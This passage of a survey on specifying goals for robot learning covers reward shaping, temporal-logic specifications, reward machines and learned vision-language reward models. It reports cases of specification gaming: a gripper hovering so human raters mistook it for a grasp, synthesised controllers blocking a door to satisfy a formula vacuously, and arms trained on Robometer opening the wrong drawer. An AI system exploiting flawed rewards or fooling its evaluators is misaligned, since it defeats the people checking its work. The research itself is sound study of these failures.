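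Klassen's slides also present the proof in terms of Q-values. The *Q-value* of an action is the long-term return the agent can expect if it takes that action now. Potential-based shaping lowers the Q-value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. Conversely, Ng and colleagues prove that any other kind of shaping can change the best policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

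A potential would have made the faulty grasp reward in the Lego task harmless, even with the wrong reference point on the brick. Suppose the potential is 0.25 while the program counts the brick as lifted and zero otherwise, and that it resets to zero when the episode ends. Without discounting, an arm that flips the brick gains 0.25 once and loses it at the end of the episode, so its return is 0 instead of 32.5. Any chance of stacking then gives a higher expected return than flipping.

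The theorem is also a partial counterexample to the claim that every translation loses something. A designer who adds hints in this form changes the specification without changing which policy is best. But the guarantee is relative to the original reward, so if that reward omits the mug's contents, the shaped reward omits them too.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn faster, or learn the task at all. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one whose initial Q-values include the potential. The potential therefore works like initial guesses about which states are promising. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit depends on the learner's initial Q-values and the size of the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can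 make the shaping more effective.

Robotics has made little use of the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of humanoid running, most successful work on robots has used direct shaping. Direct shaping rewards the robot for as long as it stays in a good state, whereas potential-based shaping rewards it for reaching that state. The Lego grasp reward is an example of direct shaping.

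### How practitioners design rewards

Research on self-driving cars provides the most detailed evidence about published rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that at least 13 used reward shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised lane changes. These are reasonable habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the ten publications the paper examined closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight explained which part of the reward was shaping and which was the real objective, or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy.

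Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the car that crashed the higher return.

A harder test of a reward function is how much risk it makes worthwhile. Suppose it gives 100 for arriving, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. A car that arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes earns 100p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is above zero whenever p exceeds one half. Driving therefore scores better than parking even if the car crashes on nearly half its trips. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards. Even the strictest made driving score better than parking at crash rates up to about 2,000 times their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United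 States.

These comparisons ignore discounting, which nearly all the publications used in training, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less. Mild penalties can also help training, because a car that is still learning crashes often, and a realistic penalty may teach it to stay parked. Learning would then be stuck, as in the Lego problem. Knox and colleagues accept this point but suggest deciding on the true penalty at the start, training with a smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

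Knox and colleagues also asked how the rewards were designed. They got answers for eight publications, and in every case the designers had used trial and error. They picked some terms, trained a policy, looked at what it did, and adjusted the terms or their weights until they were satisfied. This may be why the review found no spectacular loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. Subtler faults can survive this process. In one of the publications, the cars did not take the best line around a track, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of it.

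In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The participants chose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

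Even so, 53% of them submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one grid layout. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. Almost everyone (97%) used shaping, though any of the available algorithms could have learned from the sparse reward.

Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to the way participants thought about reward. Most (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a matching number. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible.

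For example, suppose food and water are nine steps apart and the agent has a fairly lucky trip. It walks nine steps to the food at 0.3 points each, eats for ten steps at 1 each, becomes thirsty, and walks nine steps back at −1 each. The trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, while staying at the water for the same time earns up to 8.4. The grasp reward in the Lego task has the same weakness. It is 0.25 rather than 1.0, but the arm can collect it 130 times.

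The study also found that trial and error can fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did at the real task. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking. A reward that works in one laboratory may therefore fail after a change that nobody thinks of as changing the goal. These results come from a single toy problem, but a robot's reward usually involves far more choices.

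One remedy is to compare reward functions with people's judgements before training. Knox and colleagues' crash test makes this comparison for two journeys. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. The paper tests the metric with 11 practitioners, who chose between reward functions using an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories.

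### Rewards for legged and humanoid robots

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that reward functions for walking humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune. Their own reward function, developed at Amazon, has fewer than ten. It rewards the robot for following a commanded speed and turning rate, for lifting its feet to a suitable height and for each time step in which it has not fallen. It penalises extreme joint positions, crossed or badly angled feet, a tilted torso and abrupt changes in the commands to the joints. Policies trained this way worked on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

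Even this short list is mostly about how to walk. Only the terms for speed and turning, and perhaps the one for not falling, describe the result a user would ask for. Seo and colleagues say they added a term only when needed, and they increase the penalties gradually as the robot learns to stay up longer. Knox and colleagues recommended much the same for collisions.

Terms about style can reward a robot for doing nothing. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that has to place its feet on a series of targets. The reward encourages it to keep its feet on targets it has already reached, avoid slipping and move smoothly. A robot that stands still does all three, so the designers added another term to stop the algorithm from learning to stay in one place.

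Another option is to take style out of the reward. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that robots learning to walk often developed jerky gaits that could damage them. Rather than add more reward terms, they preferred to build a smooth, repeating leg motion into the controller and let the learned policy adjust it, which took less tuning. This works when the designer already knows roughly what a good gait looks like.

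Rewards in established benchmarks have loopholes too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mainly compares methods in which language models write the rewards, but also examines the reference rewards that come with HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoids. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two raters, who both co-wrote the paper, judged all nine unnatural. Under the policies for walking and crawling, the humanoid flailed.

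To check whether strange movements like these came from the learning algorithm or the reward, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much of the reference reward as the learned policies, so the fault was in the reward. In the Lego task, the intended behaviour would have scored far higher than the flip, but here absurd behaviour earns most of the top score.

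The same paper includes a case where the omission could injure someone. In a simulated care task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itching arm. One learned policy scored well on the task's reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

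## Writing the goal as a logical formula, and what rewards cannot express

A reward adds up scores for the different things the designer cares about, so a robot can make up for doing badly on one by doing well on another. A logical formula prevents this by stating each requirement as a condition that the robot's behaviour either meets or breaks. This seems to specify a goal without losing any of it.

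Roboticists often use *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which describes how conditions hold over time. Its formulas start from *propositions*, statements such as "the robot is on the stairs" that are true or false at each time step. A *labelling function* works out from the state which propositions are true. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, describe four operators that connect propositions across time:

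- X p means that p is true at the next step.
- G p means that p is always true.
- F p means that p is true eventually, at some step.
- p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, and that q does become true.

Suppose a robot has to patrol one floor of a building, always avoid the stairs, and visit rooms A and B again and again. The formula is

G ¬stairs ∧ G F A ∧ G F B,

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". F A on its own would require only one visit to room A. G F A requires that at every step another visit still lies ahead, so the visits never stop.

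### From a formula to a controller

A synthesis program computes a controller from the formula and a model of how the robot can move. Say the floor has a hall with room A at one end, room B at the other and the stairs to one side, and the robot can move between the hall and any of these in one step. The program could proceed as follows:

1. It removes the stairs, along with any place from which the robot could not be sure of avoiding them. Here, only the stairs go.
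2. It works backwards from room A to find every place from which the robot can reach it, and notes the move to make in each. The robot should go from B to the hall, and from the hall to A.
3. It does the same for room B.
4. It discards any place from which the robot cannot reach both rooms, and repeats the search until nothing more drops out.
5. It joins the two sets of moves. The robot heads for A, switches to B when it arrives, and then switches back.

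The controller has to remember which room comes next, because the right move in the hall depends on it. A fixed rule based only on the robot's location would always turn the same way in the hall and miss one of the rooms.

When doors or people can affect the outcome, the program treats them as an opponent and searches for moves that succeed whatever the opponent does. The resulting controller is correct by construction, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that this correctness is relative to the formula, to how the propositions map onto the world, and to the modelled actions. For example, if the formula doesn't mention wet floors, the robot is allowed to drive across them.

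The patrol formula omits the deadline most people would want, so a robot satisfies it even if it waits an hour before its next visit to A, then a day, then a month. The formula also can't rank one failure above another. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that when neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, LTL can only sort policies into two groups, those that satisfy the formula and those that don't. If someone permanently locks room A, a robot that keeps patrolling B and one that drives down the stairs count equally as failures.

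### Gaming a formula by breaking its assumptions

Few robots can succeed whatever their surroundings do, so engineers often add assumptions about the environment. A common format is GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. The robot must fulfil its guarantees if the environment fulfils its assumptions:

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ).

Each a is something the environment should do again and again, and each g is something the robot should. Both sides can also include conditions that must always hold. The format is popular partly because synthesis time grows with the square of the number of states, which is manageable compared with synthesis for full LTL.

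The weak point is the arrow, because in logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose a robot should keep visiting a storeroom whose door swings out into the corridor. No controller could succeed if the door stayed shut forever, so the engineer tells the program to assume that the door opens again and again. The specification becomes G F open → G F storeroom.

| What the robot does | Door keeps opening | Robot keeps visiting | Formula |
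|---|---|---|---|
| Waits to one side and goes in when the door opens | Yes | Yes | True |
| Waits to one side and never goes in | Yes | No | False |
| Parks against the door so that it cannot open | No | No | True |

The robot that parks against the door satisfies the formula but never delivers anything. Replacing the arrow with "and" would rule this out, but the robot would then have to guarantee that the door opens. It cannot do that, so the program would report that no controller exists.

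Synthesis programs do find such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of two rows and three columns, where robots can cross between the rows only in the middle column. One robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. It may assume that a second robot keeps visiting the other two corners, and therefore keeps clearing the passage. The sensible strategy is to wait for the second robot to pass and then go through.

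The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy. Once the second robot had moved to the upper row, the first robot drove into the lower left corner, which the second robot needed to visit, and stayed there forever. If the second robot didn't set off immediately, the first robot parked in the middle passage instead. Majumdar and colleagues report that tools like slugs regularly produce such strategies.

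Their repair adds a requirement they call *non-conflictingness*. After any sequence of moves that the strategy allows, the environment must still be able to satisfy the assumptions made about it. Parking permanently against the storeroom door fails this test, because the door can then never open again. The usual GR(1) algorithm finds the winning states with three nested loops. The repaired one uses four, but its worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states. In the maze, the repaired algorithm produced the sensible strategy.

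Majumdar and colleagues also show why engineers can't get the same effect by writing a better GR(1) formula. Such a formula is true or false of a single run, and a run in which the door never opens doesn't show whether it could have opened. The requirement is about what could happen, so they had to build it into the algorithm. It is also fairly weak, because a robot could lean on the door for an hour and still meet it, as long as the robot eventually moves away.

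### A task that no reward on states and actions can capture

For some tasks no reward works, so a designer cannot always avoid the gaps in formulas by going back to rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward captures the task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest return and every other policy gets less. They consider only *Markov* rewards, which can depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on anything earlier.

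Their simplest counterexample has two states and two actions, and a robot laying a table can illustrate it. The robot stops at drawer 1 and then at drawer 2, and takes either a fork or a knife from each. The person wants one of each and doesn't care which drawer they come from. The state records only which drawer the robot is at. Let f₁ and k₁ be the rewards for taking a fork or a knife from drawer 1, and f₂ and k₂ the same for drawer 2. The four policies then have these returns:

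| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Fork, then knife | Yes | f₁ + γk₂ |
| Knife, then fork | Yes | k₁ + γf₂ |
| Two forks | No | f₁ + γf₂ |
| Two knives | No | k₁ + γk₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to f₁ + k₁ + γ(f₂ + k₂), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second. No choice of rewards or discount factor can make that happen.

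A designer could still get the table laid by rewarding a fork from drawer 1 and a knife from drawer 2, so the theorem doesn't imply that every reward leads to bad behaviour. But this reward omits the person's indifference between the two orders, which matters when something changes. If drawer 1 runs out of forks, the robot takes a knife there for no reward, then takes the rewarded knife from drawer 2, and the guest gets two knives.

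The underlying fault is the same as when a robot's variables don't distinguish two situations that call for different actions. "At drawer 2" describes the robot whether it is holding a fork or a knife. If the state included the item in the gripper, a reward for completing the pair would capture the task.

In another example from Abel and colleagues, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A less troubling counterexample of theirs involves an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one that differ only in a state the robot never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats policies with the same outcomes as interchangeable, so on that view there was no real preference to capture.

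Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by generating random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could capture some of the sets but not all. But random sets are a poor guide to what people ask of robots, so the share that rewards can capture would probably differ for real tasks.

They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, provided the designer knows how the environment works. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them, so a reward designed for one environment may not transfer to another.

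### Why discounting can change the best policy

Researchers often convert a logical formula into a reward so that they can use standard learning algorithms. Suppose a robot has to get upstairs eventually, written F upstairs. It can drive up a ramp, which takes one time step but has a 10% chance of tipping it over permanently, or it can wait for a lift that has a 1% chance of arriving at each time step. The lift will come eventually, so waiting satisfies the formula with probability 1, while the ramp satisfies it with probability 0.9.

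Now suppose the robot instead receives a reward of 1 when it gets upstairs, with γ = 0.99. The ramp is worth 0.9. The lift is worth

0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50,

so the robot takes the ramp. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the value of the lift to about 0.91, and the robot waits. But if the lift has only a 0.1% chance of arriving at each step, its value falls back to 0.50 and the robot takes the ramp again.

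Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem has no general solution. They construct a small environment and show that for any discounted reward the designer picks, some transition probabilities make the policy with the highest return differ from the policy most likely to reach the goal. This holds even if the reward can depend on the robot's entire history.

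Their proof uses the fact that almost all of a discounted return comes from the first part of a run. If the slow route is slow enough, the robot will probably still be waiting when that part is over, and its return will be close to that of a robot that never arrives. A quick route with a tiny risk of failure then scores higher. The proof also works, with small changes, for formulas about always staying safe.

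The theorem assumes that the designer must choose the reward and the discount factor γ without knowing the transition probabilities, as is usual in reinforcement learning. A designer who knew how often the lift came could choose γ accordingly.

Learning directly from the formula runs into a different obstacle. Yang and colleagues ask whether an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of trials fixed in advance. Imagine two unlabelled buttons. Each press of one has a small probability p of bringing the lift, each press of the other has the same probability of locking the robot in a cupboard forever, and otherwise nothing happens. Until a press has some effect, the robot can only guess which button is which. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

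log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. For 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), that is about 1,600 trials if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no fixed number is enough.

Yang and colleagues prove that this guarantee is possible only for formulas that can be settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "upstairs within 100 steps" but not "upstairs eventually." This is less restrictive than it sounds for many household tasks, because the person already has a rough deadline in mind, and writing it down also brings the specification closer to what they want.

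### Adding memory with reward machines

A Markov reward couldn't express the cutlery task because it couldn't depend on what the robot had already picked up. A *reward machine* adds that memory. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) describe it in *Reward Machines* as a finite state machine that specifies a reward function. It moves between a small number of internal states as events happen, and the reward can depend on the current state.

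For the cutlery, the machine starts in the state "nothing yet" and moves to "has fork" or "has knife" at drawer 1. At drawer 2 it gives a reward of 1 for the missing item and 0 for a duplicate. Both acceptable policies now have a return of γ, and both unacceptable ones have a return of 0. If the robot also observes the machine's state, it can adapt when drawer 1 has no forks. Adding the machine's state to the robot's own state makes the reward Markov again, so ordinary learning algorithms work, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains.

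The discounting theorem covers rewards that depend on history, so adding memory alone does not avoid it. Memory does help when the robot maximises its average reward per step over an endless run. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) illustrates this with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a car that visits once and then stays at home has the same long-run average as a car that never leaves home, so no reward can favour the visit. A reward machine that tracks whether the car has made zero, one or several visits can give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is exactly one. The paper proves that every LTL formula has a reward machine for which any policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. This settled a question that Alur and colleagues had left open.

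The general construction tracks which transitions the robot has seen so far, so the number of machine states can grow exponentially. The proof covers only finite environments that the robot can observe fully, and the learning algorithm reaches the best policy in the limit, with no guarantee after any finite time. A long-run average is also unaffected by any finite delay, so a car can put off its petrol stop for a year without lowering its average.

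Reward machines also depend on correct labels. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) gives the example of a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. If it mistakes another mineral for gold, it heads for the depot too early and fails the task. Parac and Nodari (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, present a method that learns the reward machine from unreliable labels. In their tests, it performed about as well as methods that used hand-written reward machines.

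### Translating instructions into formulas

Most people can't write temporal logic, so a person or a program has to translate their instructions. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, measured how often language models do this correctly. In one of their examples, "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" becomes F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula.

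| Translator | 678 instructions naming places and objects | 1,992 sentences with unfamiliar formula structures | 599 commands for a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Their own small translator, run on a laptop | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The small translator builds each formula from a fixed set of options, so its output is always valid LTL, but it can still be the wrong formula. For example, translating "Stay out of the kitchen until I call" as ¬kitchen U call adds a requirement that the call eventually comes. If nobody ever calls, a robot that stays out of the kitchen forever violates the formula.

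A translator can also request help with uncertain choices. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build the formula piece by piece. When several candidates for the next piece remain plausible, the program consults a second model, then the user if the choice is still unresolved. The user sets the success rate in advance. The guarantee of that rate assumes that new instructions resemble those used to calibrate the method, although it also performed well in tests that broke this assumption. In one test, the method translated 99% of instructions correctly with a user intervention rate of 0.378%.

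A formula can have the correct logical structure and still make a robot deliver the wrong piece of furniture. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, note that accuracies on earlier benchmarks were often above 90%, but those benchmarks didn't test whether a system could connect each phrase to the right condition in the robot's environment. In their warehouse data, for example, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock). The systems they tested handled the logical structure well, but their accuracy fell sharply when they also had to make these connections.

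## Measuring success with cameras, people and learned reward models

A specification can define success correctly and still go wrong, because someone or something has to check whether the robot succeeded. For the goal "the gripper is holding the object", the check might use a touch sensor, a program that analyses camera images, or a person watching a video. All three methods are sometimes wrong, and a robot trained on their results can learn to cause those errors.

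In the best-known example, a gripper hovered between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that people judged the gripper by watching video clips, and that the grasp looked real to them.

The evaluators wanted a real grasp, but a single camera gave them little information about depth. In a simple camera model, a point x to the side of the camera's axis and z in front of the lens appears at a position proportional to x/z. A gripper 5 cm to the side and 50 cm away therefore appears in the same place as one 10 cm to the side and 100 cm away. Size and shadows can reveal the difference, but a person comparing short clips may miss these cues.

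OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. This improved the measurement without changing the goal. It dealt only with depth, so the evaluators still couldn't see how hard the gripper was squeezing.

### Learning a reward from people's comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method behind this experiment. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network then learns a reward r̂ that accounts for the choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

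exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Two clips with equal sums each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a clip whose sum is one point higher has a 73% chance. Training adjusts r̂ to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot on r̂. If the person prefers clips in which the gripper hovers in front of the object, a network that predicts those choices perfectly will reward hovering.

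The method otherwise worked well. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

The standard versions of the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used penalise large torques at the joints. The researchers removed this penalty because people cannot see torques in a video. A robot that learns from people's comparisons of videos therefore gets little encouragement to spare its motors.

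The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In one test, a program supplied all the comparisons at the start of training, and the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In the game Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps because people can mark down bad behaviour as it appears. This would not have helped with the gripper, because the people saw the hovering and approved of it.

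### Turning a video and an instruction into a score

A training run can involve thousands of attempts, and it takes a lot of work for people to judge them all. Researchers therefore increasingly use a *reward model*, a learned function that scores the robot's behaviour, usually from camera images and an instruction.

One simple design converts the image and the instruction into embeddings and uses their similarity as the reward. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined image embeddings from five simulated tasks filmed from three viewpoints. The embeddings clustered by viewpoint instead of by task, so the reward may depend more on where the camera is than on what the robot has done.

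Researchers build newer reward models by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from many images and texts, and training it further on robot videos. RoboReward and Robometer both start from versions of Qwen3-VL.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained their model to give a whole video a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement.

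Most public recordings of robots show successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create failures. They either changed a video's instruction or cut the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial success when paired with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. Other AI models wrote the new instructions and filtered out bad examples. Without these artificial failures, the average error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.845 points to 1.450.

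*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates, for each video frame, how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the robot has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the better attempt. The training data contain over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people.

In a successful demonstration, the progress label rises evenly with time from 0 to 1, so the middle of the video counts as half done even if the robot spent the first half waiting. Liang and colleagues also play parts of videos backwards to teach the model that progress can fall, and they pair videos with instructions for other tasks and label those pairs as zero progress. Failed attempts have no progress labels, but the model can still learn from them by predicting that a successful attempt is better.

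A single frame is often not enough to judge progress. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that progress can depend on earlier actions that the current image doesn't show. For example, a mug beside the sink may or may not have been rinsed already. Robometer takes eight frames from the video so far, which helps, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it may lose information about specific past events in long tasks.

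### How accurate the reward models are

Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 examples whose scores a person had checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.665 points on the five-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, was close behind at 0.691, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an error of 0.906. RoboReward's accuracy varied widely between robots. On videos of one two-armed robot, its average error was 1.394 points, enough to confuse a perfect result with one that misses a requirement.

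Liang and colleagues measured whether reward models rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64 on videos collected in new scenes, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model. If no pairs are tied, a score of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order and 18% are in the wrong order.

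RoboReward and Robometer are both good enough to train real robots. In tests by Lee and colleagues, an arm's success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50% when RoboReward supplied the reward, and to 75% when a person judged each attempt instead. For opening a drawer, it rose from 10% to 80% with RoboReward and to 90% with a person. In a different test, Liang and colleagues raised an arm's success rate from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. They found that RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

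Lee and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on recorded videos predicts how useful a reward model is for training. In three simulated tasks, more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They conclude that accuracy on a fixed test set is an effective guide to performance in training. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious, noting that rating error, ranking accuracy and policy performance each test a different property, and that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully.

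### The CriticHack experiments

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors involving the wrong drawer, shows how much these measures can miss. The researchers trained simulated robot arms on learned reward models and used the simulator's records to check what the arms had done. The reward models received only camera images, so their mistakes could not affect the final count.

In the main task, the instruction is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. Each attempt has one of three outcomes:

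- **Success:** the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open.
- **Wrong-object failure:** the task fails and the arm opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.
- **Other failure:** anything else, which usually means that the arm made little progress.

The arm's policy is a *diffusion policy*, which produces short sequences of movements by refining random numbers in steps. It first learned from demonstrations, without a reward model. At that point it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

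Luo and colleagues then trained copies of this policy with reinforcement learning. Each run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 in all. For most of the Robometer runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the last of eight frames. As a control, they trained other copies on the true progress of the middle drawer, which the simulator measured directly. Both groups had the same starting policy, training algorithm and number of attempts. The researchers tested every final policy on the same 512 starting conditions, which they had set aside for testing.

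| Reward used in training | Training runs | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True progress of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures increased by 9.2 points more with Robometer than with the true measure (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). They rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five runs with the true measure. Only the reward differed, so the extra failures came from the reward. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result.

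Robometer's published recipe rewards progress at every step and ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. This doesn't help, because the success estimate has the same error. On recorded attempts at the drawer task, it exceeded 0.6 in 89% of failures involving the wrong object but in only 73% of successes.

Luo and colleagues also checked several other explanations. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure only if the task fails, so a policy could appear to improve by opening both drawers. They counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer, successful or not, and this count also rose more with the learned rewards. The effect persisted when they moved the 20 mm threshold to values between 5 and 40 mm. The Robometer and control policies had also moved about equally far from the starting policy, so the difference wasn't due to one having changed more.

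The effect appeared again with a second starting policy, which had already been trained with both reward models. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a reward for true progress raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6. After training with Robometer, the arm fumbled less often and opened more drawers, including more wrong ones. When the researchers compared the same starting conditions before and after training, they found that 302 attempts across five Robometer runs changed from other failures to successes, and 189 changed from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from successes to wrong-object failures, and 50 changed from wrong-object failures to successes.

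The policies behaved similarly on a real Franka Research 3 arm, without further training. Over 120 trials each, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% for the Robometer policies, compared with 10.0% for the control policies. The gap between the two trained groups was 14.2 points (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). After Robometer training, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 29 trials and the right one in 21. Those 21 successes raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, but 120 trials are too few to be sure of that increase.

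### Why the usual checks passed

Engineers often check whether a reward model separates successes from failures and whether the robot's success rate rises during training. In the drawer task, both checks gave reassuring results.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a standard measure of separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what random scoring would give on average. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, hardly better than chance.

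The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the starting policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, for which the AUROC was .914. The average is

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 ≈ .850.

The wrong-object failures contribute too little to the overall AUROC to lower it much. Even if every one of them had scored higher than every success, the AUROC would still have been about .76.

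The rising success rate was equally uninformative, because other failures were turning into both successes and wrong-object failures. Success rose from about 17% to 27% while wrong-object failures rose from 14% to 25%. An engineer would have missed the second increase without counting wrong-object failures separately.

Luo and colleagues cite a related result by Fluri and colleagues (2025), who found that a learned reward with low prediction error does not necessarily lead to low regret after optimisation. *Regret* is how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy on the true goal. This can happen in the drawer task because a test on the starting policy's attempts gives little weight to errors about the wrong drawer, and training then makes attempts involving that drawer more common. The correlation Lee and colleagues found is compatible with this, since they judged policies by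 success, which also rose in the drawer task.

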